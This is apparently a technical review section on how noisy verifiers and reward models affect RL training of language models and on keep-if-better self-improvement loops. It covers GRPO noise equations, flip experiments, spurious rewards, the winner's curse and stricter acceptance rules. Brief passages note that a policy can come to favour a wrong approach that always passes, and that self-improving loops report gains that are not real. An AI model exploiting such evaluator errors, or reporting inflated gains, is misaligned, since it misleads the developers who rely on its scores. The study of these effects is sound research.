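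Every ceiling in this section applies to a fixed evaluator. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of collecting new labels and training a new reward model at each of $k$ stages of a reinforcement learning run. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay constant and the distances $d$ add up, the final gold score rises by $\beta d \log k$. The extra gain comes from correcting the reward model's failures on unfamiliar outputs, while ordinary noise lowers the score as much as before. Gao and colleagues did not run the experiment, and the formula must fail for large enough $k$.

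The 70% cap on resampling also assumes that the policy never changes. If a developer trained the policy on its accepted outputs and it learned to match their accuracy, 70% of its outputs would be correct at the start of the next round, up from 20%. If the verifier's error rates stayed the same, 96% of the outputs it accepted in that round would be correct.

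## The case that random errors slow training without stopping it

The verifier that accepts 95% of right outputs and 10% of wrong ones took a policy from 20% accuracy to 70% and then 96% in two rounds of training. Each round multiplies the odds of a right output by 9.5, the ratio of the two acceptance rates, so a third round would bring accuracy to 99.5%.

This arithmetic assumes that wrong outputs have the same 10% chance of passing in every round. If the same wrong outputs pass every time instead, the second round doesn't improve accuracy. After the first round, the policy writes 19 right outputs for every 8 wrong ones. The verifier accepts all 27 again, because those 8 are the kind it always accepts, so accuracy stays at 70%.

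Whether evaluator error caps training or only slows it depends largely on how close the errors are to random. Researchers call errors random when their probability depends only on whether the output is right. Fresh noise satisfies this optimistic assumption, and so do fixed errors scattered over the policy's new outputs without a pattern it could learn.

### The average effect of a GRPO update

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random errors do to GRPO. For a single prompt, let $p$ be the share of the policy's outputs that are wrong. Right outputs earn an average reward of $1 - \text{FNR}$ and wrong ones earn FPR, so the average over all outputs is

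$$q = (1 - \text{FNR})(1 - p) + \text{FPR}\,p = (1 - \text{FNR}) - Jp$$

where $J$ is Youden's index. Each reward is 0 or 1, so the rewards have standard deviation $\sigma = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. In a large group, the mean and standard deviation in GRPO's formula for $A_i$, the advantage of an output, are close to $q$ and $\sigma$. The average advantages are then

$$\text{right outputs: } \frac{Jp}{\sigma} \qquad \text{wrong outputs: } -\frac{J(1-p)}{\sigma}$$

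The gap between them is $J/\sigma$. Errors in both directions shrink the gap, but right outputs stay ahead as long as $J$ is positive.

To get from this gap to a speed of learning, write $p = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$, where $z$ is a number that training adjusts. The average update to $z$ is $-p(1-p)$ times the gap, because GRPO needs both right and wrong outputs to compare. A small change in $z$ then changes $p$ by $p(1-p)$ times as much. Multiplying the two gives

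$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $t$ counts updates and $\eta$ is the learning rate. For the 95%/10% verifier and a policy at 20% accuracy, $\sigma$ is 0.44 and the gap is 1.9. A perfect verifier would give a gap of 2.5, so the errors slow the start of training by about a quarter.

### Three regimes

Every other factor in the equation is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction of training. The share of wrong outputs shrinks towards zero when $J > 0$, has no tendency to change when $J = 0$, and grows until every output is wrong when $J < 0$. Training with a verifier that has $J = 0.3$ therefore reaches the same final accuracy as training with a perfect one, but takes longer.

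Under the equation, learning also requires the policy to sometimes write a right output. If it never does, then $p = 1$ and the speed is zero, however good the verifier is. In this model, the limit on what training can reach comes from the policy's range of outputs.

Near the end of training, the cost of the errors depends on their type. If the verifier rejects some right outputs, $\sigma$ settles at $\sigma_0 = \sqrt{\text{FNR}(1 - \text{FNR})}$ as $p$ approaches zero, and the solution becomes

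$$p \approx \frac{\sigma_0}{\eta J t}$$

The share of wrong outputs falls in proportion to $1/(Jt)$, so halving $J$ doubles the number of updates needed if $\sigma_0$ stays the same. If the verifier never rejects a right output, $\sigma$ shrinks along with $p$. Then $p$ falls much faster, as $p \approx 4/(\eta^2 J t^2)$, and halving $J$ adds only about 41% to the number of updates.

Random errors can still slow training a lot. According to the equation, training that starts at 20% accuracy needs about 1.3 times as many updates with the 95%/10% verifier as with a perfect one to reach 96%, 1.7 times as many to reach 99%, and 4.2 times as many to reach 99.9%. The verifier wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers, which matters little early on, but these false rejections make up most of its rejections once fewer than about 5% of the model's answers are wrong.

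Rad and colleagues extend the model to problems with several right and several wrong approaches. The right approach that is most common at the start gradually displaces the other right ones, even with random errors. But Rad and colleagues assume that every wrong approach has the same chance of passing. If one wrong approach always passed, it would earn an average reward of 1, compared with 0.95 for right outputs, and GRPO would eventually favour it over all other approaches.

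### Testing the prediction on code

To test the equation, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to write Python programs. They used GRPO with eight outputs per prompt, 10,239 training problems and no KL penalty. A test suite supplied the true verdicts, and the researchers flipped some of them at random to set the error rates. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 updates per run. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on its first attempt.

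| $J$ | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The change of direction at $J = 0$ is clear. As Rad and colleagues acknowledge, the claim that all positive values of $J$ lead to the same accuracy is still a prediction, because the runs ended with accuracy well below 100% and the noisier runs behind the others.

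The collapse at $J = -0.1$ is also steeper than the equation implies. The drift there should be about a third as strong as with the 70% false positive rate, yet accuracy moved by 12.6 points instead of 1.8. Rad and colleagues suspect a side effect of output length. A worsening model may write longer answers, and the training software gives zero reward to any answer over the length limit, which would lower $J$ further.

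At $J = 0.3$, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to the two late-time decay rates, but those rates imply the opposite: training with the lenient verifier, which never rejects a right output, should be faster in the end. The $\sigma$ in the equation explains the result better. A model that solves 13% of problems rarely gets a reward from the strict verifier, so its rewards vary little ($\sigma = 0.19$), and dividing by a small $\sigma$ enlarges the updates. The lenient verifier gives $\sigma = 0.44$, so the average update is 2.3 times as strong under the strict verifier. With groups of eight, the ratio is only about 1.25, because nearly three-quarters of the strict verifier's groups contain no accepted output and contribute nothing to the update.

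By the same equation, false positives do more harm than false negatives while the model is mostly wrong, but the order reverses once it is right more than half the time. The more harmful kind of error can therefore change during training.

### Flipping the rewards of whole questions

The most quoted evidence for noise tolerance comes from mathematics. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 problems, using PPO without a KL penalty. They inverted the reward of every output for randomly chosen questions, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right answers earned 0. On MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, accuracy rose from 5% to a peak of 75.9% with clean rewards, and to 72.0% with rewards inverted on 40% of questions. At 50%, where $J$ is zero, training failed.

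The failure at 50% suggests that the model was learning from the small surplus of correct rewards at 40%. In another run, however, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded 40 stock phrases such as "we know that" and "let me check". Accuracy still rose by 65 points, to a peak of 70.2%, before the model began to reason in circles until it ran out of room to answer. Most of the gain from training must therefore come from bringing out abilities that the model already had. Correct verdicts were needed for perhaps the last five or six points, and flipping 40% of the verdicts reduced that part of the gain.

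The starting score of 5% probably also understates the model's ability. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), a study of benchmark contamination, found that Qwen2.5 base models are much less accurate when prompted in the official chat format. Part of any gain from such a low starting score may come from the model learning how to present its answer.

Lv and colleagues found less tolerance for errors on open-ended questions. They trained the same model against reward models of different accuracy and had GPT-4o compare the resulting policies on 200 prompts. The policy trained with an 85%-accurate reward model had a net win rate of only 4% over the one trained with a 75%-accurate model, but 25% over the one trained with a 65%-accurate model. The weakest reward model's scores also clustered near the middle, so its accuracy may not be the only cause of the larger gap.

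### Flipping groups or single outputs

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, asked whether the arrangement of the flips matters. They trained Qwen3 8B with GRPO on MBPP, a set of short Python problems with three tests each, and rewarded each program by the share of tests it passed. In one arrangement, they inverted all the test results for a prompt's 16 outputs together. In others, they inverted the results of individual outputs, or single test results, independently. They redrew the flips every time a prompt came up.

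Flipping whole groups did little harm at moderate rates. Clean runs averaged 0.890 out of 1 over two fixed evaluations late in training. Runs with up to 20% of groups flipped were within 0.01 of that average, and runs with 30% flipped were 0.02 lower. The peak score was 0.08 lower at 40% and 0.30 lower at 50%. Each setting had only three to six runs, evaluated on 90 test problems, and the 95% confidence interval at 20% runs from a loss of 0.029 to a gain of 0.018. Plesner and colleagues warn that these results do not establish a safe error rate, which is more cautious than their title suggests.

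Flipping 10% of individual outputs or test results lowered the best score from 0.900 to between 0.854 and 0.864, while flipping 10% of groups lowered it only to 0.891. The pattern was the same for a second model, GLM4 9B, though most of these settings had only one or two runs.

The difference follows from how GRPO compares outputs. Inverting a whole group reverses the sign of every advantage in it, but the outputs are still compared consistently. If a share $f$ of groups is inverted, the average update is $1 - 2f$ times the clean one. Individual flips make the comparison within a group inconsistent. Suppose all 16 outputs for a prompt are right. Under group flips they all receive the same reward, so the update is zero. If each output has a separate 10% chance of a flip, 81% of such groups contain at least one false rejection, and GRPO makes a right output less probable. These mistakes cancel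 on average, but they add noise to training and become more common as the policy improves.

Lv and colleagues had assumed the opposite, that flips of individual outputs would only make rewards sparser and barely affect the result. Both could be right for their own algorithms, since PPO compares each output with a learned estimate of the expected reward rather than with its group.

Real checkers seem to fall between the two arrangements. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which false rejections clustered strongly within groups of eight outputs to the same question (an intraclass correlation of 0.53, where 1 would mean they always occur together). This clustering is less harmful than an inversion. If a checker rejects every right output because the reference answer has an odd format, the whole group scores zero and the model learns nothing from it.

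Plesner and colleagues also replaced the flips with judge models that predicted whether each program would pass each test. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy's score peaked at 0.871. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 early in training and then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge awarded kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct results, but a smaller share of the results accepted by the 4B judge were correct.

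The random flips are redrawn each time, whereas these judges' settings should give the same program nearly the same verdict each time. Similar programs probably also lead to similar mistakes. There was only one run per judge, and the judges differ in more than their error rates. Even so, a loss of 20 points, compared with two points from flipping 30% of groups, is a strong reason not to use the random-flip results to predict how training with LLM judges will go.

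### Where tolerance runs out

The equation for $p$ leaves out the model being trained, but the model clearly matters. In Gupta and Joshi's account of the study by Lv and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of questions flipped. That leaves $J$ at 0.4, which should only have slowed training. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to Llama's weaker reasoning. Small group sizes may also have contributed. The equation describes an average over very many outputs, but real groups are small, and Rad and colleagues note that this adds random drift to the average movement. Drift could overwhelm a weak signal, but nobody has shown that it did so here.

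A KL penalty changes the prediction, because training then settles where the penalty's pull towards the starting policy balances the push from the rewards. A smaller $J$ weakens that push, so training settles closer to the start. Suppose a policy begins at 20% accuracy, with a penalty that would let a perfect verifier bring it to 95%. By Rad and colleagues' equation, the 95%/10% verifier brings it to 92%, and a verifier that rejects 70% of right outputs and accepts no wrong ones brings it to 76%. More training does not close the gap to 95%. Weakening the penalty would, but it might also give the policy more room to find errors that are not random.

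A fixed training budget has a similar effect, because a slower run has not got as far when the budget ends. Gupta and Joshi report that El Mansouri and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-Corrected GRPO*, found losses of between 0.2 and 30.7 points from independent random flips, depending on the model. Those runs had a fixed number of passes through the data and a KL penalty. They also left out clipping, a standard GRPO safeguard that limits how far one update can change a token's probability. Restoring it in a short test recovered about six points, so part of the loss may come from the training setup. (The paper's main proposal, a correction for known error rates, is a separate matter.)

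Some errors that look random are systematic. In *Noisy Data Is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) replaced reference answers with wrong answers that the model itself had produced. According to Gupta and Joshi, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. With these labels, the verifier always rewards a mistake the model already tends to make. This is the pessimistic assumption from the start of the section, applied to each question separately, and it explains how this paper and *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* can reach such different conclusions without contradicting each other.

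### Improvement from random rewards

If rewards have nothing to do with correctness, $J$ is zero and a model should not improve, but Shao and colleagues (2025) found an exception in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. As Gupta and Joshi recount, Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse when trained the same way, and most of the Qwen gain disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

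Shao and colleagues use clipping, which limits how much an update can change a token's probability, to explain why random rewards can raise a model's score. With a typical limit, an update can multiply a token's probability by no more than 1.2. A token with a probability of 0.01 can therefore rise only to 0.012, but a token at 0.9 can't reach the limit because its probability can't exceed 1. Random rewards push all tokens up and down equally often, but clipping restricts increases more for rare tokens, so the model drifts towards what it already does most. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code. If that habit also makes its answers more accurate, strengthening it raises the score. Rad and colleagues leave clipping out of their derivation because its effect is small compared with the main term, but at $J = 0$ the main term is zero, so only small effects such as clipping remain.

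*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) offers a rival explanation, that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest of the text correctly 54.6% of the time, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that the model could not have seen, only correct rewards gave steady gains. In a repeat of the original experiment, the instruction-tuned version of the same model gained very little. On this account, random rewards help the model recall memorised answers, and some of the measured gain comes from fixing the bad formatting of its initial answers.

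*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes both accounts. It argues that the bias from clipping is too small for the model to learn from, and that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are. It also reports gains on models outside the Qwen family, which Qwen's memorisation of test data could not explain. Its own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to a strong model, because most of its outputs are already right and most accidental rewards therefore go to right outputs.

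*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) suggests that this explanation is incomplete. It compares two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its main pre-training and one from slightly later. Both learned from the same stored outputs with the same random rewards, but the results differed, so something in the model being trained must matter as well as the quality of the outputs. Researchers haven't settled on any of the three explanations, and more than one could be true, since the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

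Noise tolerance is hard to measure when a model improves even with uninformative rewards. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a reward with no information produced 74% of the gain from correct rewards. A noisy verifier that kept three-quarters of the gain would therefore look robust there, even if its verdicts contributed almost nothing. The flip experiments above provide stronger evidence because they used other models and included a setting with $J = 0$, where Rad and colleagues' model gained only 0.6 points and Lv and colleagues' model failed to learn.

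Many results lack that protection. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and MATH-500 is among the most common tests. Gupta and Joshi recommend that researchers include a random-reward run, more than one model family, and a benchmark published after the model was trained.

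## When the gain from a change is smaller than the evaluator can measure

Training can still improve a model when the evaluator makes random errors, because each update only has to be right on average. As the model improves, though, the remaining gains usually get smaller while the evaluator's noise stays the same size. Once a typical gain is smaller than the noise, progress may stall or continue, depending on how the developer uses the scores.

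Gradient training adds up many small adjustments without needing to test whether each one was an improvement, and their errors partly cancel. If each update makes 0.1 units of progress on average, with a random error of 1 unit, then after 100 updates the total progress is 10 units and the total error is also about 10. After 10,000 updates, the progress is 1,000 units and the error is about 100.

Suppose a keep-if-better loop accepts or rejects each change using an evaluator that is right 55% of the time, and all changes help or hurt by the same amount. If half of the proposed changes help, then out of 100 the loop accepts about 28 helpful ones and 23 harmful ones, so it still improves. If only 15 in 100 help, it accepts about 8 helpful changes and 38 harmful ones, and it gets worse. In this simple case, the loop improves on average only if the share of helpful proposals is larger than the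 evaluator's error rate, here 45%. Small gains therefore keep the loop from improving only when too few of the proposals help.

Gradient training avoids this problem because it compares outputs. When most outputs are bad, it makes the bad ones less probable. But a developer who picks the best-scoring checkpoint from a training run is again making keep-or-reject decisions.

### How many comparisons a small gain takes

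During training, a policy's outputs for the same prompt tend to become more alike, so the evaluator has smaller differences in quality to detect. If quality and the evaluator's noise have equal standard deviations, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71. If the standard deviation of quality then falls to a tenth of its earlier value and the noise stays the same, the correlation drops to 0.10. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in a group, so its updates don't shrink as the differences in quality do, and noise makes up a larger part of each update. Estimating the right direction as accurately as before then takes roughly 50 times as many outputs.

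The same problem affects comparisons between two versions of a system. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a quality gap of 0.2 on the formula's scale means that a judge prefers the better version 55% of the time. The number of independent comparisons needed to detect a preference rate of $p$ is about

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

For $p = 0.55$, an 80% chance of detecting the preference with a two-sided test at the 5% level requires about 780 comparisons. Half the gap requires about four times as many, or 3,100, and a tenth of the gap requires about 78,000. A gap of 1 requires only about 35.

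These numbers hold only if the sole problem is noise. A fixed error of 0.2 in favour of the old version would hide the improvement completely, however many comparisons the judge made.

### The winner's curse

When a developer picks the best of several noisy scores, the highest score is often the one that most overestimates the true quality. Similarly, the highest bidder in an auction is often the one who most overestimated what the item was worth. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) worked out how large this effect is in a keep-if-better loop, which keeps a change only if it scores higher.

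Their loop starts each generation with the current version of the system, called the incumbent. A language model proposes $K$ changed versions, and the loop scores them and the incumbent on the same $n$ test items, marking each answer right or wrong. The usual rule, greedy acceptance, replaces the incumbent with the highest-scoring changed version if that version scores higher than the incumbent.

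Only items on which the two versions get different results affect the measured gain. If the results differ on a share $q$ of items and the true gain is $\Delta$, the gain measured on $n$ items has variance $v/n$, where $v = q - \Delta^2$. The loop can therefore resolve only differences of around $\sqrt{v/n}$ or more. In Hu and Tang's experiments, $v$ was between about 0.03 and 0.2. With $v = 0.1$, this standard error is 7.9 percentage points for 16 items and 2.0 points for 256. Detecting a true gain of 2 points as reliably as in the calculation above would take about 2,000 items.

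How far to trust a measured gain also depends on how much the candidates really differ. If their true gains have standard deviation $s$ and the measurement error has variance $e^2 = v/n$, the reliability ratio is

$$h^2 = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + e^2}$$

The share of the variance in measured gains that reflects real differences depends on the number of test items. If true gains have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points and the noise variance per item is $v = 0.1$, that share is 0.06 with 16 items and 0.51 with 256.

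Part of the error is common to all candidates. If the incumbent happens to do badly on the test items, every candidate looks better by the same amount, which doesn't change their ranking. To rank them, Hu and Tang therefore use a ratio $h_w^2$ that counts only each candidate's own error, which made up roughly half of the error variance in their runs. On fresh test items, the best-scoring candidate's gain is overstated on average by

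$$(1 - h_w^2)\,\sigma_w\,m_K$$

where $\sigma_w$ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured gains around their common error, and $m_K$, as in the formula for best-of-n, is the average height of the best of $K$ draws from a standard bell curve (1.03 for four candidates). In the 16-item example, $h_w^2$ is 0.11 and $\sigma_w$ is 5.9 points. The winner looks 6.1 points better than the average candidate but is really better by only 0.7 points. If the average candidate is 5 points worse than the incumbent, the apparent improvement is really a loss of about 4 points.

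### Accepted changes that do harm

The acceptance rule adds to the overstatement because it discards the cases in which the noise was unfavourable. With a measurement error of 8 points, a single candidate that is truly 8 points worse than the incumbent scores higher than the incumbent 16% of the time. When it does, the loop records an average gain of about 4 points, although accuracy has dropped by 8.

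Hu and Tang show that a loop can keep accepting harmful changes indefinitely. Suppose that every candidate is worse than the incumbent by the same amount, and that the loop draws new test items for each generation. If greedy acceptance keeps a candidate with probability $p$, true performance falls on average by $p$ times that amount per generation, even though every accepted change shows a measured gain. With four candidates that are all 2 points worse, 16 items and $v = 0.1$, split equally between common and individual error, the loop accepts a candidate about 71% of the time and loses 1.4 points per generation. With 256 items, it still accepts one 37% of the time and loses 0.7 points. Adding candidates increases the loss, because it becomes more likely that at least one will outscore the incumbent by chance.

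A stricter threshold would help. If the candidates' errors are independent, the best threshold for a single decision is $-\mu e^2/s^2$, where $\mu$ is the average true gain of a proposal. For example, if true gains average −5 points with a standard deviation of $s = 5$ points, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of $e = 8$ points, the loop should reject any measured gain below 12.8 points. Greedy acceptance uses a threshold of zero, which is best only if the average true gain is zero.

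Hu and Tang's proof of steady decline doesn't cover loops that reuse the same test items, as most real loops do. In these loops, once a lucky candidate becomes the incumbent, later candidates have to beat its inflated score on the same items. If the incumbent's score is 10 points too high and a new candidate doesn't share that luck, the candidate needs a true gain of more than 10 points to score higher. Hu and Tang suggest that this "lock-in" may protect a loop from harmful changes, while also causing it to reject useful ones.

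### Loops that rewrite their own instructions

Hu and Tang tested the model on loops in which small Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions. In each generation, the language model saw some of its mistakes and proposed four rewrites. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). In one set of runs, Hu and Tang also scored every candidate instruction on 600 items that the loop never used.

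The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites were better than the current instruction, and the average rewrite lowered the score by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Using a larger model to propose the rewrites made little difference. Accepting proposals on noisy scores is dangerous when most proposals are bad, as they were here.

Hu and Tang then ran a pre-registered study with new held-out items and eight runs per setting. By the end, the loop's own score exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when it used 16 test items, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256. On TREC, using more items also increased the true gain. The gain rose from 13.7 points with 16 items to 24.2 with 256 for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the 7-billion-parameter model. On GSM8K, the number of items had no clear effect on the true gain,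 and no setting gained more than about 3 points.

An earlier exploratory study found a loss on Banking77, but the steady decline did not appear in the new runs. The 16-item loops finished only 0.6 points below their starting accuracy, well within the uncertainty. Their own scores rose by 12.5 points, but this progress was not real, and most of the effort spent on the loops was wasted.

Reusing items may be part of the reason. With 16 items, the measured gains of changes accepted against an already selected incumbent were too high by 5.2 points on average, while the model for fresh items predicts 9.7. In one comparison on TREC, loops that drew new items every generation accepted twice as many changes as loops that reused items, but gained 14.4 points rather than 21.3. With three runs each, this is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that fresh items will improve a loop's results.

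The runs most relevant to small gains start from an instruction or program that already works well. Hu and Tang did such runs with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, using both their own loop and GEPA, a popular program in which a language model improves prompts by studying their failures. The table gives average gains in percentage points.

| System and task | Test items | Gain on those items | Held-out gain |
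|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, TREC | 16 | 14.8 | −1.5 |
| Loop, TREC | 256 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Loop, Banking77 | 16 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Loop, Banking77 | 256 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 25.0 | 1.6 |
| GEPA, TREC | 256 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 25.0 | 4.1 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 3.7 | 1.9 |

With 16 items, the reported gains are almost entirely false, but with 256, the loop's reported gains are close to the true ones. GEPA's true gains did not grow with the number of items, including when it started from a one-sentence instruction. A small test set allows many more proposals for the same number of evaluations, which may make up for the worse choices.

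MIPROv2, another prompt optimiser, chooses from a fixed pool of instructions, so the number of items it tests them on mainly affects which ones it picks. On TREC, it gained 11.4 points on held-out data when it used 256 items and 5.8 when it used 16. On Banking77 with 16 items, it reported a gain of 5 points, but the programs it returned were 1.6 points worse than the original.

A simple program can check the answers to all of these tasks, so the overstatement comes from using too few items, not from a biased judge. An LLM judge would add its own random noise and systematic errors. The experiments also cover only instructions and fairly small models, and they don't show how a loop that edits code or trains a model would behave.

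### Stricter acceptance rules

If greedy acceptance keeps too many harmful changes, the loop can require more evidence before accepting one. *PACE* (Shawn, 2026) proposes a test that works like a series of bets. The test starts with a stake of 1 and bets half the stake on the candidate whenever the candidate and the incumbent get different results on an item. A win for the candidate multiplies the stake by 1.5, and a loss halves it. The loop accepts the candidate once the stake reaches 20. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the loop can check after every item and stop early.

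Shawn tested this on small Qwen2.5 models that edited their own prompts, with 40 test items and a separate audit set of 120. In one experiment, the starting prompt contained a harmful instruction, and removing it brought a large gain. Greedy acceptance made about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them did not help on the audit set. PACE accepted only the one real improvement. In another experiment, no large gain was available, and randomness in the models' answers made the scores noisy. PACE accepted almost no changes, while greedy acceptance made 13 to 21 per run. Between 72% and 100% of those greedy changes did not help on the audit set, and the weakest model lost 4.9 points under greedy acceptance.

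Hu and Tang's results are less encouraging. With 16 items, a rule that used a pilot study to set its threshold finished 2.1 points below greedy acceptance, averaged over 32 pairs of runs. A rule that chose a candidate on half of the items and confirmed it on the other half finished 1.6 points below. Neither difference was statistically clear, but neither rule showed any sign of an advantage. A conventional significance test (McNemar's) did much worse on TREC, reducing the gain by 7.4 points for the smaller model and 12.3 for the larger one. In eight runs of the smaller model, the test accepted only two changes, while greedy acceptance accepted 22, of which 18 helped.

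The two studies differ mostly in the size of the improvements available. Shawn's planted improvement was worth more than 50 points, which any reasonable test will detect. Hu and Tang's loops had to accumulate smaller gains over several steps, and a rule that rejects most harmful changes also rejects many of these gains. PACE needs at least eight wins to accept a change, and 16 items rarely provide that many. In Hu and Tang's data, thresholds set from a pilot study improved single decisions on fresh items, by about 0.8 points each over greedy acceptance with 16 items. This advantage disappeared over whole runs with reused items.

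PACE's 5% guarantee also applies to each candidate separately, so it doesn't cover a long run in which earlier results on the same items influence what the loop proposes next. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, designed a rule called REUSE for this case. The model that proposes changes is given no scores and learns only which candidate the loop accepted, if any. The possible histories of these decisions are countable, so REUSE can divide a total error allowance among all the tests that could arise. With 95% probability, every change accepted during the run is then a true improvement.

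The cost is a threshold that rises as the run goes on. The smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 d L}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the share of items on which the two versions get different results, and $L$ grows with the number of rounds and accepted changes. For example, with 2,000 items, eight candidates per round and $d = 0.1$, the smallest detectable gain is 2.7 points in the first round. By round 100, after five accepted changes, it is 6.9 points. A loop that finds its largest improvements first will therefore have to clear its highest thresholds when only small gains remain.

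In 200-round runs on a classification task, with test sets of 2,000 or 10,000 examples, REUSE accepted no false improvements, while up to 20.7% of the changes other methods accepted were false. Its final performance was within 0.04 percentage points of the best of those methods. As in Hu and Tang's study, better decisions did not produce a better final system. They are still valuable if a developer needs to know which changes worked, or if a harmful change could have serious consequences.

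### A ceiling that depends on the acceptance rule

A strict rule can also impose a limit of its own. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, study systems that change their harness (the prompts, code and tools around a language model) but leave the model itself alone. Their first rule accepts a change only if it improves performance on tasks that the system used to fail by at least a set amount, and if its average effect on tasks that used to succeed, up or down, is no larger than $\delta$. To be safe, the rule assumes that all of $\delta$ could be a loss. If performance is scored from 0 to 1, the rule can't validate any further improvement once the system reaches

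$$1 - (1 - Z)\,\delta - \varepsilon$$

where $Z$ is the current failure rate and $\varepsilon$ is the total allowance for measurement error. If the score is simply the success rate, with $\delta = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this happens at a success rate of about 86%. Past that point, the failures that remain are too few for a gain on them to outweigh the losses that the rule allows for.

The first rule has this ceiling because it assumes the worst about how much each candidate loses on tasks that used to succeed. Cai, Zhang and colleagues' second rule measures that loss instead, so it can accept improvements above the ceiling. But it needs more precise measurements as the system approaches a perfect score. For any procedure that rarely accepts a harmful change, they construct a case in which the expected number of test runs is at least $Z/10u$, where $u$ is the distance from a perfect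 score and $Z$ is held fixed, so halving the distance doubles this minimum. In their example of an improvement that the second rule can validate, the amount of testing they show to be sufficient grows much faster. The number of tasks and the number of runs per task both grow roughly with $1/u^2$, so the total number of runs grows roughly with $1/u^4$.

Noise doesn't set a fixed level beyond which improvement is impossible, but the amount of evaluation needed to confirm each improvement has no upper limit. For a developer with a fixed budget, this can have much the same effect as a fixed limit on improvement.

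### How often published studies check

In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) calculated how much a loop's measured score would rise if none of its proposals made any difference. If the loop tested 99 such proposals with independent errors and accepted each one that scored above the current best, it would accept about four. The measured score would rise by an average of 2.5 times the standard deviation of the noise, or 12.5 points if the standard deviation is 5 points. Accepted changes and a rising score are therefore poor evidence that a loop works.

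An audit of 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving found that 60% tested the final system on tasks not used to choose changes, and 22% checked the results of two or more complete runs. Only 19% included a control such as random feedback, and 19% used an acceptance rule that allowed for noise. An AI assistant did most of the classification and seems to have been too generous. In a random sample that people also classified, the first two figures were 45% and 14%. These figures describe what the studies reported and don't show that the systems failed to improve.

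Some of the studies contain direct evidence of overstated gains. Athanor retested 23 top candidates and found that 19 had scored higher the first time than their average in later tests. The Mendel Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites itself, improved from 50.8% to 93.2% accuracy on the 60 tasks used for selection, but its final version gained only 10.0 and 13.3 points on two other benchmarks. Those benchmarks contain different kinds of tasks, so poor transfer may explain some of the gap.

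Measuring the result is still a problem when a model is trained by gradient descent. Hu and Tang cite *Phantom Gains* (2026), an audit of self-training methods, as showing that measured gains can be artefacts of the evaluation.

Testing on a small set of unused items partly solves this problem. In Hu and Tang's 16-item runs, scoring the first and latest instructions on 64 new items took a tenth as many evaluations as the loop. It removed the average overstatement and cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 points to 5.7. But the average true gain in those runs was only 6.2 points, so 64 items are enough to detect a false gain of 20 points but not to confirm a real gain of 3.

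New items are also not enough if the same judge scores them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng point out that the audit then repeats the judge's systematic errors. If ten accepted changes each raise the judge's score by 1 point for a reason unrelated to quality, the audit will overstate the total gain by 10 points, however many new items it uses.

### Telling a measurement stall from exhausted capability

When a loop stops improving, there may be no improvements left to find, or the loop may be producing improvements too small for its evaluator to detect. The loop's own scores look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a researcher could stop the loop, generate many new candidates from the incumbent, and score all of them, including those the loop would reject, on a large new test set with a more trustworthy evaluator. The problem is measurement if many candidates are truly better than the incumbent,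 and the proposals if almost none are. The researcher should then test the apparent winners again on a second new set, because the highest scores among many candidates overstate how good those candidates are.

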